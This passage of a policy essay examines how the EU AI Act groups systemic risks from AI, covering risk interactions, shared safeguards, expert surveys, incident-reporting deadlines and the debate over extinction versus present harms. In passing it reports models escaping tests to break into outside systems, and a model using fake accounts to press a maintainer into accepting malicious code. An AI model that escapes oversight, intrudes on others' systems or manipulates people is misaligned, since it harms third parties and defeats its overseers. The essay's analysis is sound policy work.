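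The Commission could avoid part of this dispute in the Hugging Face case because one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a commercial product. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, defines a model to include its versions with few or no safeguards, so OpenAI could hardly claim that the test version was unrelated to the one it sold. This argument would not cover the internal research model that caused most of the trouble. The Code is also voluntary, and signing it cannot extend the Act to activities that the legislators exempted.

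A narrower route is also available, which is to show that a company failed to report an incident. This is much easier to prove than an inadequate risk assessment. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped testing and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

In this first period, the AI Office's known work on systemic risks has focused mostly on loss of control and security. None of the published accounts mentions a request about discrimination, hallucination or the environment, but they only outline the questions, so the AI Office may have asked about more. Recent events may also explain this focus better than the legal definition does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all disclosed in 2026 that their models had entered other organizations' systems during tests, and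 an office with 40 safety staff could hardly have started with anything else. A lending model that rejects the same people everywhere causes no comparable incident, so the AI Office would have to look for the problem or hear about it through the complaint tool and the channel for downstream companies that it has opened.

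## The argument from common causes and interactions

The lists of systemic risks in research and law put very different dangers side by side, mostly without explaining what connects them. One possible explanation is that the dangers have the same causes and make one another worse. Several researchers have argued for parts of this, and put together, their argument has four steps:

1. The same capabilities, such as persuasion and the ability to act without supervision, contribute to several harms.
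2. The same conditions, such as races between developers, opaque models and slow regulation, raise many of the risks at once.
3. Harm of one kind makes harm of other kinds likelier or worse.
4. So anyone who assesses the risks separately will misjudge the total.

If this is right, a government with one team for cyberattacks, another for elections and another for jobs could misjudge the overall risk even if each team does its own work well.

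### One capability, several harms

A skill trained for one purpose is usually useful for others. Grey and Segerie point out that a model that is good at programming might also be able to copy itself. The same skill can help a criminal break into a hospital's network. A chatbot persuasive enough to win over voters could presumably also talk pensioners out of their savings, and in the UK test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. One jump in ability could therefore raise the risks of election manipulation, fraud and loss of control together.

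Bad tendencies can also occur together. Kolt and colleagues cite research in which models that produced insecure code also tended to give malicious advice and act deceptively, though these faults have no obvious connection. A developer who finds one has good reason to look for the others. But this evidence concerns faults within a single model and has no bearing on emissions or unemployment.

Risks can share a cause without being alike. Electricity causes both house fires and electric shocks, but a smoke alarm protects people only from the fires. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes each risk on seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm and whether it involves one AI system or several. Sudden loss of control and geopolitical risks have different entries on all seven. Many of those entries are "variable", which weakens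 the contrast, but the two are still different kinds of risk.

The same capability can also raise one risk while lowering another, so two risks that depend on it may not rise together. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of advances that enable more sophisticated cyberattacks and improve the tools for defending against them. Persuasive chatbots can talk people out of conspiracy theories as well as into them.

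The point about shared capabilities is still useful to people who test models, because one good test of a model's persuasiveness could inform assessments of both election manipulation and fraud.

### One race, several risks

Suppose a developer learns that a rival will release a new model in two weeks, and cuts its own testing from six weeks to two. It may test less for bias, false statements and signs that the model resists oversight. The shorter testing makes all three faults more likely to reach the public, even though none of them causes the others.

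The taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues lists races and slow regulation among its fifty sources of risk but does not link them to particular harms. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) draw some such links in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. They use Toby Ord's concept of an existential risk factor, a situation that may not itself be an existential risk but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

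Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram starts from AI's effects on cybersecurity, on social media and on the balance of power among states, companies and citizens. Arrows lead from these to dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and environmental catastrophe. In one short path, AI surveillance makes a permanent repressive regime more likely. In a longer one, recommendation algorithms spread falsehoods about vaccines, and people may then lose trust in health officials and respond badly to the next pandemic. The researchers tentatively judge that rivalry between states deserves particular attention, because it affects five of the six sources of existential risk they consider.

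Counting arrows is a crude way to compare causes, since one strong effect could matter more than five weak ones. Rivalry seems to affect two of the five only by diverting money and attention from them. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call such comparisons "speculative at best". They also chose to say little about AI's benefits, so the diagram can't show whether AI raises or lowers existential risk overall.

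They wrote before the release of ChatGPT and argued that AI need not be very advanced to act as a risk factor. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, limits systemic risks to those specific to the most advanced models. An ordinary recommendation algorithm could make a pandemic worse and still fall outside the Act's rules on systemic risk.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race by having 338 participants compete in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a one-in-five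 chance of ending after each further round.

The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players who faced a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those who faced 60%, and players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Looking for other patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han found that the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one. They also found that after a round in which both had played safe, a player who was further ahead was less likely to take the risk, but this result was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not in another.

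The experiment therefore somewhat supports the idea that carelessness spreads between rivals, but it needs to be repeated, because the researchers found the pattern only after their predictions had failed. It can't show that racing makes people careless in the first place, since every participant was in a race. The players risked only their own winnings, whereas a company that releases an unsafe model endangers other people, which might make it even less careful. However, Sienicki and Sienicki note that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the incentives.

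Even if races make developers careless, that is a weak reason to group the resulting risks together, because almost any new technology has rival developers and slow regulators. Victorian railway companies competed fiercely and lawmakers were slow to regulate them, which made both train crashes and investment fraud more likely, but nobody needed a single category for the two.

These conditions also affect only some of the risks. Opacity makes it harder for a rejected loan applicant to contest the decision and for a developer to find out whether a model has hidden aims, but it does not affect how much electricity a data center uses.

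### When one harm leads to another

A common cause can increase two risks that have no effect on each other. In an interaction, one harm changes the probability or severity of another.

Researchers have proposed many interactions. Kasirzadeh describes a cycle in which governments increase AI surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance, until democratic institutions weaken. Schön and colleagues describe another, in which AI makes misinformation easier to produce, misinformation contributes to deregulation, and deregulation benefits the people spreading the misinformation. Kolt and colleagues imagine AI running the water supply that cools the data centers AI depends on, so that a single failure could have much wider effects. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a longer chain, in which an AI race raises international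 tension and an authoritarian regime then uses AI for a cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system.

These stories are all plausible, but none includes an estimate of how often it would happen. Detail can make a story more convincing even though every added step makes it less probable.

Uuk and colleagues treat the economy and democracy as separate categories of risk, but *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (2026) reports a link between them. In survey data from 37,079 people in 38 European countries, those who believed that AI replaces jobs were less satisfied with democracy than those who believed that it creates them. General pessimism could explain this difference, so the researchers also ran experiments with about 1,200 people in each of Britain and the United States. Participants who saw AI presented as replacing jobs reported a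 greater loss of trust in democracy, and were less willing to engage politically with AI's development, than those who saw it presented as creating jobs.

The experiments measured the effect of a belief about jobs, and that belief could be wrong. In an article from LMU Munich, Armin Granulo, one of the researchers, notes that AI's actual effect on the labor market is still limited. Democracy could therefore lose support because of an economic harm that never happens. The experiments also do not show how long the loss of trust lasts or whether it changes how people vote.

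*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports a survey experiment on AI in public administration. People who read a favorable account of the government's use of AI trusted the government somewhat more but felt less in control, so the same use of AI can strengthen one support of democracy while weakening another. When the researchers made participants aware of the tensions in delegating decisions to AI, both trust and the sense of control fell.

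Some interactions reduce risk. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, 37.5% of respondents expected AI to replace workers' skills and reduce employment and wages, and these respondents tended to favor taxing and regulating it. If politicians adopted such policies, slower adoption of AI might also mean fewer biased decisions and fewer systems for criminals to attack. These preferences are compatible with the finding that fear for jobs makes people less willing to engage politically, because a voter can want a tax on AI and see no point in campaigning for it.

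A visible incident can also dampen risk by prompting developers and regulators to respond. In the months after the break-ins of July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing one form of training, and the European Commission began to question them about loss of control. Nobody has measured whether these responses made anyone safer. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that feedback can dampen a disruption as well as reinforce it, so researchers have to establish which it does in each system.

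Remedies can also interact with existing problems. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) discusses the detailed explanations that hospitals introduce to help doctors judge an AI system's advice. A doctor who is already overloaded may find the explanation too much to read and accept the advice without checking it. The paper also offers a wider model of how such problems feed into one another, but describes it as conceptual and in need of empirical validation.

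### Why few links have numbers

The number of possible links between risks grows much faster than the number of risks. Twenty-four risks form 276 pairs (24 × 23 ÷ 2), or 552 possible effects if A's effect on B can differ from B's effect on A. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds that lets experts revise their answers after seeing others' responses. The experts also rated the vulnerability and responsibility of various groups, and the researchers decided that asking for finer detail would overburden them.

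The 24 risks include competition between developers, which is mainly a cause of other risks. If an expert rates competition as dangerous because it leads to unsafe releases, and also takes those releases into account when rating cyberattacks, the two ratings partly count the same harm, so adding up the ratings would not give a valid total. The study is still a reasonable guide to what worries specialists, though it cautions that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts.

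Incident records are another place to look for links. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI plausibly harmed a child or could have done so, and counts which harms occur together and which failures accompany them. For each incident, it records one harm to the individual, one to a wider group or institution, and only the most immediate failure when a report named several. If a company released a chatbot without an age check because it was rushing to catch up with a rival, the paper would record the missing check but not the rush. Counts like these can show which harms tend to occur together, but they will often miss the more distant causes on which the argument depends.

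Researchers can model links between risks with Bayesian networks or copulas. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities that analysts can update as evidence arrives. A copula is a mathematical description of how strongly several quantities vary together, with no assumption about which causes which. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* recommends both methods and illustrates Bayesian networks with a simple example in which misalignment, poor testing and hostile attacks lead to harm.

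Finding numbers to put into such models is much harder. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) leaves network models of compound effects to future work. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe the wider problem that the technology changes too fast for a stable scientific consensus to form. Kasirzadeh would like to see simulations of her theory but acknowledges uncertainty about how different feedback loops interact.

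### Two risks with a 10% chance each

We can check part of the argument with arithmetic alone. Suppose a cyberattack that closes a region's hospitals and a wave of false medical advice each have a 10% chance of happening this year, and each would cause one unit of harm. If they are independent, the chance that both happen is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. The expected loss, or the average over many such years, is 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 units.

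Now suppose the attack raises the chance of false advice to 30%, because frightened patients go looking for help online. The probability that both happen is then 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%. False advice can also spread in a year without an attack, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%, so its overall probability is 12%. The expected loss is 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.22, which is barely higher than before, but the two events are three times as likely to happen together.

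A common cause can raise the chance of both disasters happening together without changing the expected loss. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance of a race between developers. A and B can happen only if there is a race, in which case each has an independent 30% chance. Each risk still has an overall chance of 10% (⅓ × 0.3), so the expected loss is again 0.20. But the chance of both is now ⅓ × 0.3 × 0.3 = 3%.

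The table also includes a case in which the attack prompts the government to adopt better rules and the chance of false advice falls to 2%.

| | Independent | A makes B likelier | A makes B less likely | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of A | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of B | 10% | 12% | 9.2% | 10% |
| Chance of both | 1% | 3% | 0.2% | 3% |
| Expected loss if both together cost 2 units | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.192 | 0.20 |
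| Expected loss if both together cost 10 units | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.208 | 0.44 |

Separate assessments can still get the average harm right. As Sienicki and Sienicki explain, when the total harm is the sum of the separate harms, expected losses add up whether or not the risks are independent. The figures must use the same units, cover the same period and count no harm twice. Each must also be correct for a world in which the other risks exist. If a team studied false medical advice in isolation and put its chance at 10%, it would be wrong, because attacks on hospitals raise the true figure to 12%. If it allowed for those attacks, it would report 12%, and adding that to the other team's figure would give the right total of 0.22.

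Adding the expected losses from two disasters understates the total when they do more harm together than the sum of each alone. If false advice spreads while the hospitals are closed, patients have no doctor to correct it. Suppose the combination causes ten units of harm instead of two. The expected loss is then 0.28 if the risks are independent and 0.46 if the attack makes false advice more likely. The joint disaster accounts for 0.30 of that 0.46, and neither team would have had reason to calculate its probability. As with the ten hospitals that share a model, the size of the error depends on an invented figure for how much worse the combination is. Researchers would have to estimate that figure for each real pair of risks, and they haven't done so for most pairs.

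The reason the risks coincide also matters. The probability that A and B occur together is 3% whether the attack encourages false advice or a race causes both, but the two cases call for different action. Under the simpler assumption that each disaster causes one unit of harm, preventing the attack reduces expected harm by 0.12 if the attack encourages false advice, because it also prevents some of the false advice. If a race causes both, preventing the attack reduces expected harm by only 0.10, while preventing the race reduces it by the whole 0.20. Unlike a copula, a Bayesian network can distinguish these cases, provided its arrows are correct.

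### Connected risks and one kind of risk

Kasirzadeh argues that the study of AI's risks should be unified because the risks interact. She describes a "risk fragmentation problem", in which separate groups work on social, catastrophic and existential risks, each with its own terms and methods, and dangers that fall between the groups can build up unnoticed. She adds that methods can move from one field to another. For example, some researchers worked on making models interpretable to find out why a model had treated someone unfairly, and others now study models' internal mechanisms in the hope of preventing an existential catastrophe.

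Her proposals still keep two kinds of oversight within one framework. For a sudden catastrophe caused by a superintelligent AI, she wants central control similar to the nuclear non-proliferation regime. For the gradual accumulation of damage, she wants a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find. Her case for unification is therefore a case for sharing information and methods, and it would hold even if the risks had little else in common.

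Causal links are also a poor way to decide which risks belong in one family, because they extend to risks outside AI. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen draw arrows from AI to pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. If a causal link were enough for membership, all of these would belong, even a pandemic with a natural origin. The links among AI risks are very uneven. Cyberattacks and loss of control depend on many of the same skills, which tests can measure. It's hard to think of a comparable link between a stolen election and the suffering of farm animals, except that hurried developers might neglect both.

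The argument does show that people who assess different risks need to compare their assumptions, especially about shared causes and disasters that would be much worse together. In the example of the race, one team could correctly report a 10% chance of a cyberattack and another a 10% chance of false medical advice. Both figures would rest on the same one-in-three chance of a race, but a minister who read the two reports would probably multiply them and conclude that the chance of both events was 1%. The correct figure is 3%, but someone would have to notice that both teams had assumed the same race to reach it.

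## The argument from shared safeguards, and its cost to priorities

Risks with different causes can call for the same response. A fire brigade puts out fires, cuts people out of crashed cars and pumps water from flooded cellars. These emergencies have little in common, but each needs trained people, a vehicle and someone to answer the phone at night. A town would waste money by setting up a separate service for each.

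The practical argument for grouping systemic risks from AI is that if the same measures reduce many of them, one body should oversee them through one procedure, whether or not the risks resemble each other. Separate bodies could each reject a measure that is worthwhile overall. Suppose an independent audit of a new model costs €10 million and reduces the expected harm from cyberattacks, election manipulation and discrimination by €4 million each. An agency responsible for only one of these risks would find that the audit costs more than it saves, but a body responsible for all three would count €12 million in reduced harm and order the audit.

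### What 76 experts thought would work

The example assumes that an audit helps against all three risks. The best evidence on whether real safeguards do so is a survey by Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They collected safeguards from the literature, had 15 people at an AI safety conference rate an early list of 37, and settled on 27. They then invited 303 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction and discrimination to take the survey, and 76 completed it.

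The experts rated on a five-point scale whether each measure would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias and discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They also each chose the ten measures they thought would work best together. More than 40% of the experts chose each of the following eight measures, and almost two-thirds chose independent audits.

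| Measure | Agreement in the weakest risk area | Agreement in the strongest risk area | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70% | 91% | 21 |
| Risk assessment before release | 70% | 86% | 16 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66% | 75% | 9 |
| Outside check of how a company tests its models | 63% | 83% | 20 |
| Independent audit of the model before release | 62% | 87% | 25 |
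| Risk committees, risk officers and internal audit | 59% | 79% | 20 |
| Red lines set by a third party | 51% | 78% | 27 |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51% | 84% | 33 |

The gap is a rough guide to how widely useful a safeguard is. Whistleblower protection has the smallest gap, perhaps because an employee can report any kind of danger. Filtering has the largest gap. A filter can catch a request for a virus's genome, but it is unlikely to catch a model that treats one group of loan applicants slightly less favorably, because each answer looks ordinary.

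The top five measures all help reveal problems. Red lines and filters, which would directly stop a model from doing harm, had the backing of only about half the experts in the area where support was lowest. The survey therefore supports sharing the work of finding problems more than sharing the remedies.

The experts' written comments suggest a division between sudden and slow harms. Some thought that audits might miss bias and slowly developing risks. They considered emergency drills useful against acute threats but hard to design for bias or the erosion of democracy. They had similar doubts about unlearning, or removing a dangerous ability from a trained model. A developer can at least try to remove knowledge of how to design pathogens, but bias is spread through much of what a model has learned.

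All of this is opinion about what would work. Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well, and that a competent regulator supervised them, which removes the usual reasons safeguards fail. Agreement that a measure reduces a risk also doesn't establish how large the reduction is or what the measure costs. Only six of the 76 experts worked in industry. Twelve specialized in weapons of mass destruction, but the results pool everyone's answers, so most of the ratings for that risk came from people with other specialties.

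The choice of measures also limits the result. All 27 are steps a model's provider could take, so the experts could not rate a better-funded electoral commission against an audit. In response to an open question about other measures, some suggested fines, liability for damages, stricter data protection and public consultation about risks to democracy.

### The Code's common procedure

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets one procedure for the four risks that every provider must assess and any others a provider identifies as systemic. The provider writes scenarios of how the harm could occur, gathers outside information, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin because tests can miss things and safeguards can fail. If the risk is not acceptable,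 the provider must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model where necessary, and assess the risk again. It must also judge whether the model's overall systemic risk is acceptable and give the AI Office its reasons.

One procedure can still treat different harms differently. When a model has been involved in a serious incident, the deadline for the provider's first report depends on what happened:

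| Harm | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the model itself | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The provider must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. A power failure in which nobody dies must be reported sooner than a death, presumably because the deadlines reflect how soon other people need to act rather than how severe the harm is. A regulator can warn other power companies within hours of a failure, but it cannot help someone who has already died.

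The reporting period starts when the provider learns of its model's involvement or has good reason to suspect it. OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20, a week after the break-in ended. If the Code covered that test, which is disputed, the first report was due by July 25.

Discrimination by a model that five lenders share has no such moment, because the pattern stays hidden until someone compares the lenders' records. A court may then take years to decide whether anyone breached a duty. Yet the first report must include the dates of the incident and the chain of events behind it. Damage to an election is not on the list, so a provider would have to report it only if it came with a listed harm, such as a breach of fundamental rights.

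### What tests can measure

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, has published six studies by outside experts on how to classify general-purpose models. The studies cover computing thresholds, capabilities, safety tests and reach, and do not represent the Commission's position. In one of them, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) compared the tests available for the four specified risks. He found the tests for cyberattacks quite mature, and those for manipulation and loss of control at an early stage.

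One manipulation test measures whether a model can talk another AI into transferring money. For loss of control, Vanschoren cites METR's "time horizon", the length of the tasks an agent completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Both are informative about ability, but the first doesn't involve a human, and the second doesn't show whether a model is inclined to escape supervision. The replays of the UK incident in 2026 came closer to measuring that inclination, though models now often suspect they are being tested.

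Social harms are even harder to measure. A provider could report that its new model completed 34 of 50 hacking tasks and the previous one only 20, but nobody can give a comparable score for whether the losers of an election will accept the result. Experiments can measure persuasion, but the results depend on the setting. In the study of universal basic income, one open conversation changed opinions about ten times as much as eight weeks of covert persuasion. A provider that tested only the conversation would have measured a real effect but would still have had a poor idea of how its product affects voters in everyday use.

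A common procedure may therefore lead staff to focus on whatever they can measure clearly. If they must show results before a release date, they have good reason to improve the hacking test again and postpone the vaguer problem.

A bias toward measurable harms does not explain which risks the Code's drafters put on the mandatory list. They included manipulation and loss of control, for which tests were least developed, and left out discrimination, although researchers had long tested models for biased output. The bias is more likely to appear later in the procedure. For the four specified risks, the Code requires measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. For other risks, a provider may use different criteria if such levels are unsuitable. Providers therefore don't have to invent a score for the health of a democracy, but the AI Office may have no clear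 threshold for judging when a provider has gone too far.

Vanschoren proposes testing in two tiers. All general-purpose models would go through inexpensive tests of capability, manipulation and loss of control. The most capable models would then face more demanding safety tests, as would any model intended for a sensitive field such as medical diagnosis, even if it is less capable. The second tier would cover the shared model in the ten-hospital example. But testing the model would not reveal how many hospitals depend on it, so the regulator would also have to find that out.

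### What a provider can answer for

AI providers are responsible for their models but not for the institutions that use or depend on them, although those institutions also affect how much harm occurs. This is much as car makers are responsible for their brakes but not for speed limits, badly lit junctions or the number of ambulances, all of which affect how many people die on the roads.

The Code tells providers to consider sources of risk beyond the model, including the number of users and the vulnerability of the social environment the model may affect. But most of its suggested safeguards act on the model or on access to it. They include cleaning the training data, filtering outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests and releasing it in stages. A provider that identified a weak electoral system as a source of risk could do nothing to strengthen it.

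In the hospital example, the provider can make failures rarer and warn its customers about them, but only the hospitals can keep enough staff who know how to work without the model. Similarly, a provider can stop its chatbot from favoring a candidate, but it can't make people trust the courts or keep local newspapers in business. Few people would want a company to have that much power, since taking responsibility for the health of a democracy would require it to decide which kinds of political persuasion were healthy.

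It is therefore reasonable to hold providers responsible for what their models contribute to a harm, but not for the whole outcome. Providers also have information that others need, such as how many hospitals or lenders use a model and how often it fails. A single AI regulator could collect this information and pass it to the health ministry or the electoral commission, which would still be responsible for the remedy. The argument from shared safeguards supports this much centralization, but it does not support putting the AI regulator in charge of protecting elections, since the regulator controls few of the things that keep an election fair.

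### Does fear of extinction distract from other harms?

Even with shared safeguards, someone has to decide which risks get the most money and staff. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called on laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for at least six months. It gathered more than 30,000 signatures, but some researchers criticized it because they thought it emphasized speculative risks over harms that AI companies were already causing.

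Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, describe the complaints on both sides. People who work on bias and inequality fear that work on existential risk takes money, students and political attention away from them. People who work on catastrophe reply that fixing biased software may be like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic, and some of them deny that their side has more resources. Bristow and colleagues also warn that the two camps are stereotypes and that many people's views fit neither.

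In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the fear of distraction in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. In the first experiment, all groups then rated whether AI would cause, or could cause, various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The third included all of these questions.

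The existential headlines made people see AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If they were a distraction, they should also have lowered people's ratings of immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Their effect on those ratings was mixed:

| Effect on ratings of immediate harms | AI's capability to cause them | Likelihood | Impact |
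|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (3,000 people) | +0.18 out of 5 | Not asked | Not asked |
| Study 2 (3,000 people) | Not asked | +0.36 out of 10 | −0.42 out of 10 |
| Study 3 (4,800 people) | +0.12 out of 5 | +0.07 out of 10 | +0.11 out of 10 |

Only the first figure, an increase, is statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and without the correction about three would pass the 5% threshold by chance even if none were true. The fall of 0.42, the only result that suggests distraction, narrowly misses the threshold after correction (P = 0.051) and did not reappear in the larger third study. Participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

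This is good evidence that alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about present harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary that cites the experiments, calls the claim of distraction simply untrue. But the main results are ratings, and a participant can give every risk nine out of ten without making the trade-offs a minister faces when assigning ten inspectors. The experiments also measured what members of the public thought just after reading a few headlines, so they do not show how years of such coverage affect grants, newspaper space or parliamentary time. Hoes's own summary, in a University of Zurich announcement, is more careful and states that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present problems.

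### Does a broad list dilute attention to catastrophe?

Nobody seems to have tested the opposite fear in a comparable experiment, but simple arithmetic illustrates it. If the AI Office divided its 40 safety staff evenly among the four specified risks, each risk would have ten people. The Code also gives a dozen examples of other risks for providers to consider. If the office divided its staff evenly among all 16, each risk would have two and a half people.

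No sensible office would divide its staff like this, and one person who understands a model's training may help with several risks. The AI Office's known work on systemic risk has concentrated on loss of control and security, so the breadth of the legal list has not yet diverted it from the most extreme dangers. People who care about discrimination currently have more reason to complain about its priorities than people who worry about those dangers.

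A broad list may even help the people who most fear catastrophe. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose more when messages dealt with nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health problems. This concern may not lead to support for stricter control of advanced models, because someone worried about their job may want retraining instead.

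### Why extinction dominates the arithmetic

Much of the dispute about priorities comes from expected value, which is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. A one-in-10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people alive has an expected toll of 800,000 deaths, eighty times that of a harm certain to kill 10,000 people.

The difference becomes far larger if extinction also counts as a loss for the people who would otherwise have lived in the future. If there would have been a trillion of them, the expected toll of the same risk is about 100 million. Even a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction would have an expected toll of about 100,000, enough to outweigh the certain harm. On this reasoning, almost any chance of extinction outweighs almost any harm that humanity would survive.

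In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price defends the more modest principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. One of his examples is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who warned against launching in the cold. NASA's managers aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. For a technology that could threaten the whole species, Price suggests that the acceptable risk is at most about one in ten million, roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight.

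Philosophers call one objection to such reasoning "Pascal's mugging". If tiny probabilities of enormous harm always count, a stranger can demand your wallet by threatening a harm so great that even a minute chance of it outweighs your money. Price accepts that this is a problem in general but replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median estimate was a 5% chance of an outcome such as extinction from human-level AI. That answers the objection if the estimate is roughly right, but the estimate is based on informed guesses.

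Another objection is that the size of a risk does not show how much good a budget can do. Suppose €10 million spent on hospital software would certainly save 50 lives, while the same money spent on research into controlling AI would lower the chance of extinction by one in ten billion. If only people alive today count, the research saves 0.8 lives on average, so the hospital software is better. If a trillion future people count as well, the research saves about 100 lives and is better. But if the research is only a tenth as effective, it saves about ten, and the hospital software is better again. The decision then depends on whether the research lowers the chance of extinction by one in ten billion or one in a hundred billion, which no experiment could distinguish.

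Expected value also doesn't account for who suffers. A million small losses spread over a population count the same as an equal total loss concentrated on people who were already badly off. Bristow and colleagues trace part of the dispute to this point. Researchers who study catastrophe tend to seek the greatest good for the greatest number, including future generations. Those who study present harms give more weight to people who already bear the heaviest burdens, a disagreement that better forecasts would not settle.

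Price's principle avoids some of these problems because it concerns only which risks deserve attention. A town that takes floods seriously will build a dam and watch the river, but it will also buy ambulances. Price wants researchers to work on both immediate and long-term risks, and on the connections between them.

### Near-term and long-term as four questions

Some of the conflict comes from poor labels. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that people who contrast "near-term" with "long-term" risks treat four separate questions as one: how advanced the AI is, how far into the future its effects reach, how certain those effects are, and how extreme.

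A system need not be advanced to have long-lasting effects. A lending model that shuts out the same families for decades is ordinary technology, and Prunkl and Whittlestone warn that researchers may neglect such cases if they assume that current systems have only immediate effects. In the break-ins of July 2026, by contrast, some of the most advanced models did something that people had long regarded as a distant worry, and the damage was limited and immediate.

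Poor labels also lead people to argue past each other. Nick Bostrom warned that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. In reply, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni used a survey to argue that experts did not expect such AI soon. But two other researchers pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on when it would arrive. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was over how important and useful it is to work on the problem now.

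### Agreement on measures without agreement on reasons

People can also agree on a policy for different reasons. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. Such an agreement suits cases where a practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as something such agreements have made possible.

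Limits on AI surveillance are a good candidate for a shared safeguard, because people can support the same law without agreeing on why. One person may support it because the police already misuse cameras, and another because a future government could use surveillance to make its values permanent. Stix and Maas also suggest military AI, disinformation and the publication of research that criminals could misuse. Incident reporting is another candidate, since a large majority of the 76 experts surveyed thought it would help in all four risk areas.

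Stix and Maas see three weaknesses in their proposal. The agreement may break down when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out where it ends. Reaching it quickly may cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. And the parties may agree only on vague words. Systemic risk is open to this third weakness, since everyone can agree that companies should assess "systemic risks" while disagreeing about whether discrimination is one of them. A rule that a company must report a cybersecurity breach within five days leaves much less room for such disagreement.

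A more ambitious proposal is to treat all the work as one field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that AI safety should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whether the harm is a biased decision or a catastrophe. They point out that a language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason: both were in its training text. They want researchers on both kinds of harm to share conferences and journals, and they oppose separate "ethics" and "safety" teams at AI companies.

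Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer the fear of dilution by arguing that work on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority. They think it should come first if, and only if, it reduces more harm than other work, and they suspect that it doesn't.

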